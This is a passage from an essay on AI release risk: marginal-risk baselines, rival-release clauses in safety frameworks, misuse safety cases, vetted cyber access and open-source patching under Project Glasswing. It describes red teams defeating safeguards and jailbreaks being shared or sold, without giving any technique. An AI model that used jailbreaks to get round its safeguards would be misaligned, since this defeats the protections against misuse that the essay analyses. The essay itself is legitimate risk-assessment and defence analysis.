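*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, gives evidence of the additional risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Under this test, the additional risk from open models differs by type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, but they regard models adapted to make sexual images of a particular person as a new risk.

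How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. An open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, less compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to evade, and almost none compared with another open-weight model of equal ability. All three comparisons can be correct. An analyst who chooses the last one assumes that the earlier release was harmless, or at least that nobody can do anything about it now.

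Comparing what models can do also misses changes in who can use them. Suppose 1,000 approved customers have access to a dangerous ability through a closed model, and an open-weight model then gives 100,000 people the same ability. Testing the two models would show no difference, but a hundred times as many people could now misuse the ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) avoids this mistake by calling the added risk minimal only if the ability is already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such a baseline, and that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow later.

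### Ten small steps

Suppose a developer approves any release that raises risk by no more than 10% over the previous model. After ten releases that each raise it by the full 10%, the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its original level, although every release passed the test. Each 10% applies to a larger total, so the tenth release adds 2.4 times as much risk as the first. If these figures describe risk per user and the number of users doubles over the same period, total risk is 5.2 times its original level.

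The *International AI Safety Report* made this objection in 2025, warning that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk" could lead a developer to release an unacceptably dangerous model by accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which credits the argument to Alaga and Chen (2025), adds that developers use different baselines and sometimes compare their models with those of competitors. Risk could then rise across the industry without any company noticing.

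One answer is to measure how much risk has built up since a fixed baseline. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. In the ten-release example, a developer that allowed risk to rise by at most 50% above its original level would have to stop, or add safeguards, at the fifth release. But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for deciding about a single release. If everyone already has tools far better than those of 2023, withholding one more model may prevent very little harm. A developer therefore also needs a current baseline to see what its own decision would change.

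Another answer is that defences improve between releases. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate this, and open models may help defenders too. If better defences cut risk by 5% each time, ten releases raise it by 55% instead of 159%. Keeping risk level would take a cut of about 9% per release, or about 44% a year with a new model every two months. Software companies might manage that for some kinds of attack, since they can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but laboratories, hospitals and vaccine makers can't move that fast.

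### When a rival has gone first

Some developers' safety policies take account of what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic said it would also acknowledge the overall risk in that case and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

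The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible, because if anyone can download a dangerous model, strict filters on a similar one mostly inconvenience honest biologists. But the rival's model may be harder to use or less well known, so some people who would misuse the more popular one may never switch to it.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival also sets a limit that moves with rivals' safeguards. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests. A rival releases a similar model that stops 80%, so the company relaxes its own safeguards to 85%. Another rival then releases one that stops 60%, and the company drops to 65%. It has stayed ahead each time, but it now lets through 350 of every 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 10. Only the condition about overall risk can prevent this, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether that condition is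 met.

Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping a trial is reasonable if it would measure only ability. But a cheaper model with no new abilities may reach many more people, so the developer still has to estimate who will use it and whether its safeguards will work on them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could soon be free to download. If the frontier has moved far enough ahead by then, an open-weight model with that ability would qualify for the lighter measures, even though its developer could never recall it.

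## Which safety arguments hold when almost anyone can afford the system?

A developer can't rely for long on a high price to keep dangerous users away from an AI model, but it can still argue that the model is safe for some other reason. That argument may hold for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, but fail for one that people have downloaded. The history of weapons offers limited help in judging such arguments.

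### How far weapons are a guide to AI

Cheap AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and it helps them much more than cheap rifles help people threatened by armed groups. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 a bank used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the general method, in which a model learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it.

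Most uses of AI are harmless or useful, so restricting it sacrifices far more benefits than restricting missiles does. Dynamite is a closer comparison, since governments hesitated to control it while mines and railways relied on it. Lack of skill and fear of prison still keep many people from misusing AI, as they did with weapons. A company can also monitor how customers use a hosted model and close their accounts, while a rifle factory had no such control over the rifles it sold.

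In other ways AI is harder to control than weapons. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or buy back every copy. AI can also spread faster. The Kalashnikov took most of a decade to get from Soviet factories to a Hungarian insurgent, while open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a high-performance model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its misuse or enforce its safeguards.

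Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful control. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute notes that this control took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

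Toner thinks AI is like this imaginary case. Governments can track the huge computing clusters that train the most advanced models, but the computing power needed for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls every year. Export controls on chips may therefore limit who can build the best model, but they won't stop somebody from running an older one at home.

#### Is AI a normal technology?

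In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also argue that safety is not a property of a model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen defences outside the model, such as email filters.

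The dating apps that Anthropic shut down support this argument, since the fraud was in the billing and advertising, which were never part of the model's input. But a model's abilities limit what anyone can do with it. A model that can't find software flaws won't help a hacker find them in any setting. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is also a poor guide to how quickly criminals will adopt AI, because criminals don't have to train staff or satisfy a regulator before they try a new tool.

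In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects more broadly that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology, though she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how much jobs will have changed by 2035. Her objection matters most for future systems. It doesn't help much in judging whether a phishing filter or a model's refusals will prevent more fraud today.

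### The worst user could do little harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an "inability" safety case, which is based on the model's limited abilities. If even the most dangerous user could do little harm with the model, this argument holds whoever the new users are.

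The composition effect doesn't weaken a safety argument based on a limit on harm per use, but the volume effect does. If nobody can do more than $100 of damage with one use, 10 million harmful uses could still cost victims $1 billion. The developer therefore has to set the limit based on the largest plausible number of harmful uses.

It is also the best argument for a downloaded model, because it doesn't depend on safeguards that users can remove. However, the claim has to cover everything people might later do with the model, including retraining it or connecting it to better tools. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. The developer of a hosted model could then add safeguards, but the developer of a downloaded one would need to have left a wide margin at release.

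Trials with novices can't establish this kind of claim, because the most dangerous user of a biology model is probably a trained biologist with a specific gap in their knowledge, not a student who has never worked in a laboratory. For hacking, developers can't make the argument at all about the leading models of late 2026, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network on every attempt.

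### Total expected harm stays under a limit

A developer can argue that safeguards keep the expected harm low even when a model has dangerous abilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical hosted assistant. It considers novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

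The developer first collects harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. A red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) then tries to get useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. For each red-team member, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

The developer tests account bans separately. Red-team members keep accounts that would have been banned, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to open new ones. It then combines the curves to estimate *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards.

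Suppose a novice could usefully make *Q* such requests a day with an unprotected model. The work for *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days, and the safeguards lengthen it to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*). Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same progress, only later. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, then

*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*.

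The delay matters because people give up. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which gives a distribution *f*(*t*). They also estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, and the expected damage from a success, *D*. The yearly risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people persist for each length of time. The developer calculates *R* for the protected assistant and subtracts the *R* that would exist without any assistant. (The published formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, which must be a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for it.)

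Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year make an attempt and the safeguards triple the time each step takes.

| How long they keep trying | People | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.125 | 1.14 | 0.20 |

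Three months with the protected assistant help as much as one month with the unprotected one, so both give a 0.2% chance of success. The protected assistant adds 0.075 successes a year (0.20 minus 0.125). If each success does $100 million of damage, the protected assistant adds $7.5 million of damage a year, compared with about $101 million for the unprotected one. The developer releases the protected assistant only if its added damage is below a limit chosen in advance.

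#### What happens when more people try

Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts a year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and think a developer can allow for this by choosing cautious values. But a fall in price does not affect the calculation unless the developer changes *a* or *f*(*t*).

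If cheap AI attracts 900 more people a year and they are as patient as the first 100, the protected assistant leads to 2.0 successes a year. Only 0.125 would have happened without it, so the added risk is 1.875, which is 25 times the earlier figure. If all the newcomers instead give up within a month, the protected assistant adds no successes among them. Safeguards that slow people down work best against casual users, who are often the people a low price attracts.

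A larger audience also weakens the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that people who mean no harm may discover a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) and share it with people who do. They therefore want the red team to keep working after release, searching the internet for new jailbreaks and even buying them on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to pass the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

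They tested that month in a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to do the work. The result depends on example values in what the paper calls a toy model, and on the assumption that news of the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. A month would also be too slow for attacks that take days, a case the paper leaves to future work.

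If people can download the model, *E*(*r*) falls to almost nothing and the developer can't ban accounts, fix jailbreaks or restrict access. The table's "unprotected" column then applies, and the 900 impatient newcomers whom the hosted model's safeguards would have stopped add 1.8 successes a year. The developer could still argue that total harm will be low enough, but it would have to show that the unprotected model meets the limit, without usage records to show how many people were trying.

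### Only vetted users get the dangerous abilities

Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 illustrates this argument. The two are the same model at the same price, but only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement in June at $10 per million input tokens. The price had fallen by 20% by November, but the cut did not give Fable users access to Mythos.

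Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills used to fix a flaw can also be used to exploit it. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, summarises the rules. Higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. Individual researchers can apply for the level for defensive work, but only organisations can get the level for simulated attacks. All users must let Anthropic retain their data. By 15 December, users at the defensive level must stop using API keys, which criminals have often stolen.

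Vetting can work for a hosted model, but choosing the right customers is not enough. Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets those abilities without applying. Approved users can also have their accounts stolen or employ someone dishonest. If each approved organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Anthropic can detect some breaches and close the accounts, so a breach need not lead to a disaster.

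Access has widened quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, but released a safeguarded version less than three months later. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Each step makes a useful tool available to more defenders, but also increases the number of accounts an attacker could steal.

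Vetting doesn't work for a downloadable model, because anyone the developer approves could pass the file on. Vetting users of a hosted model also becomes much less useful when an open-weight model with similar abilities appears.

### The claim holds until a stated date, price or rival release

A developer can admit that a safety claim won't last and say in advance what would end it. It might promise to redo the assessment after six months, if a task becomes cheap enough for ordinary criminals, or if someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Clymer and colleagues similarly describe a safety case as a continuing process whose assumptions the developer must keep revisiting.

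These conditions can arise at very different times. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in cost $168 in the AI Security Institute's test. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same break-in would cost $10 in about 15 to 21 months. But if open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, as they have recently, one would match Astra's ability much sooner. A developer that watched only the price could keep making a claim for a year after it stopped being true.

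When a safety claim about a hosted model expires, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can warn them with a new assessment but can't change the copies they already have. A safety claim that will expire is therefore a poor reason to release a model's weights, unless the developer has shown that society will be ready when it expires.

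#### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argues against indefinite attempts to keep dangerous models from spreading, which she thinks would become more invasive and less effective each year. But she criticises supporters of open models who show that such attempts would fail and leave the argument there, because the danger remains.

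Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread. Developers can delay the spread, as they do now when they keep their best models private. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for example through uplift trials, so that preparation begins sooner. Toner wrote that it often took a couple of years for an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster to need only a gaming chip. More recent estimates of 6 to 12 months suggest that planners now have less time.

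#### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to use an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

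Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic also searches this software itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows the results up to 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
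| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is human review, and that it hasn't had the capacity to report some flaws it knows are real. Users also aren't protected by a patch until they install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the totals differ because VulnCheck counted the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. Cornelißen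 also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

The larger count is the better measure of patches, but VulnCheck is right that the work is shifting to maintainers. No outside firm checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them and assessed 25, of which 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones.

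Anthropic's own accuracy figure, 94.2%, applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Curl is a single project, so its experience may not be typical either. But false alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on real flaws. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search in which every finding is checked and documented before it is reported. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws reported. More checking seems to help, although it is far easier with 120 findings than with 38,000.

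Maintainers may already have run out of time to fix flaws before open-weight models match the abilities Mythos Preview had in April. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would have matched those abilities between August and early November. The lag may be longer for the larger jumps in ability of 2026, which would give maintainers more time. So far attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those flaws, but it is little evidence about the thousands of others whose details are still secret and which a capable open-weight model might rediscover.

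Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). After that period, the technical details become public. A company may hurry to meet a short deadline, but a volunteer with 45 reports to check may miss it, and attackers would then have instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw.

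### Society can withstand the misuse

The remaining argument is that society can keep the damage tolerable even though people will misuse the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of diffusion. It groups possible measures by whether they avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage afterwards.

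Suppose police deter 30% of attempts at AI-assisted fraud, email filters block 60% of the rest, and banks recover half of the money that criminals still steal. The remaining loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14% of the original. Attempts could then grow about sevenfold before total losses returned to their old level, even though no single measure is very effective.

The argument's great advantage over vetting and safeguards is that it applies equally to hosted and downloaded models, because the defences don't depend on who controls the model. Clymer and colleagues show how it could fit into their calculation, where better defences reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does.

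How well it works depends on the type of misuse. Banks can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can fully undo the spread of a fake sexual image among a teenager's classmates. For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. Some would take years, so governments would have to start well before an open-weight model could give novices serious help with an attack.

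A developer can't make this argument alone, because it doesn't run the banks, hospitals and software projects that would have to cope. It would need evidence from them that their defences already work, or it would have to commit to delaying release until they do. Toner herself is not confident that adaptation will be enough. She thinks that if AI advances very fast, society might face several new kinds of misuse at once, perhaps along with economic disruption and international turmoil, and she is pessimistic about how it would cope.
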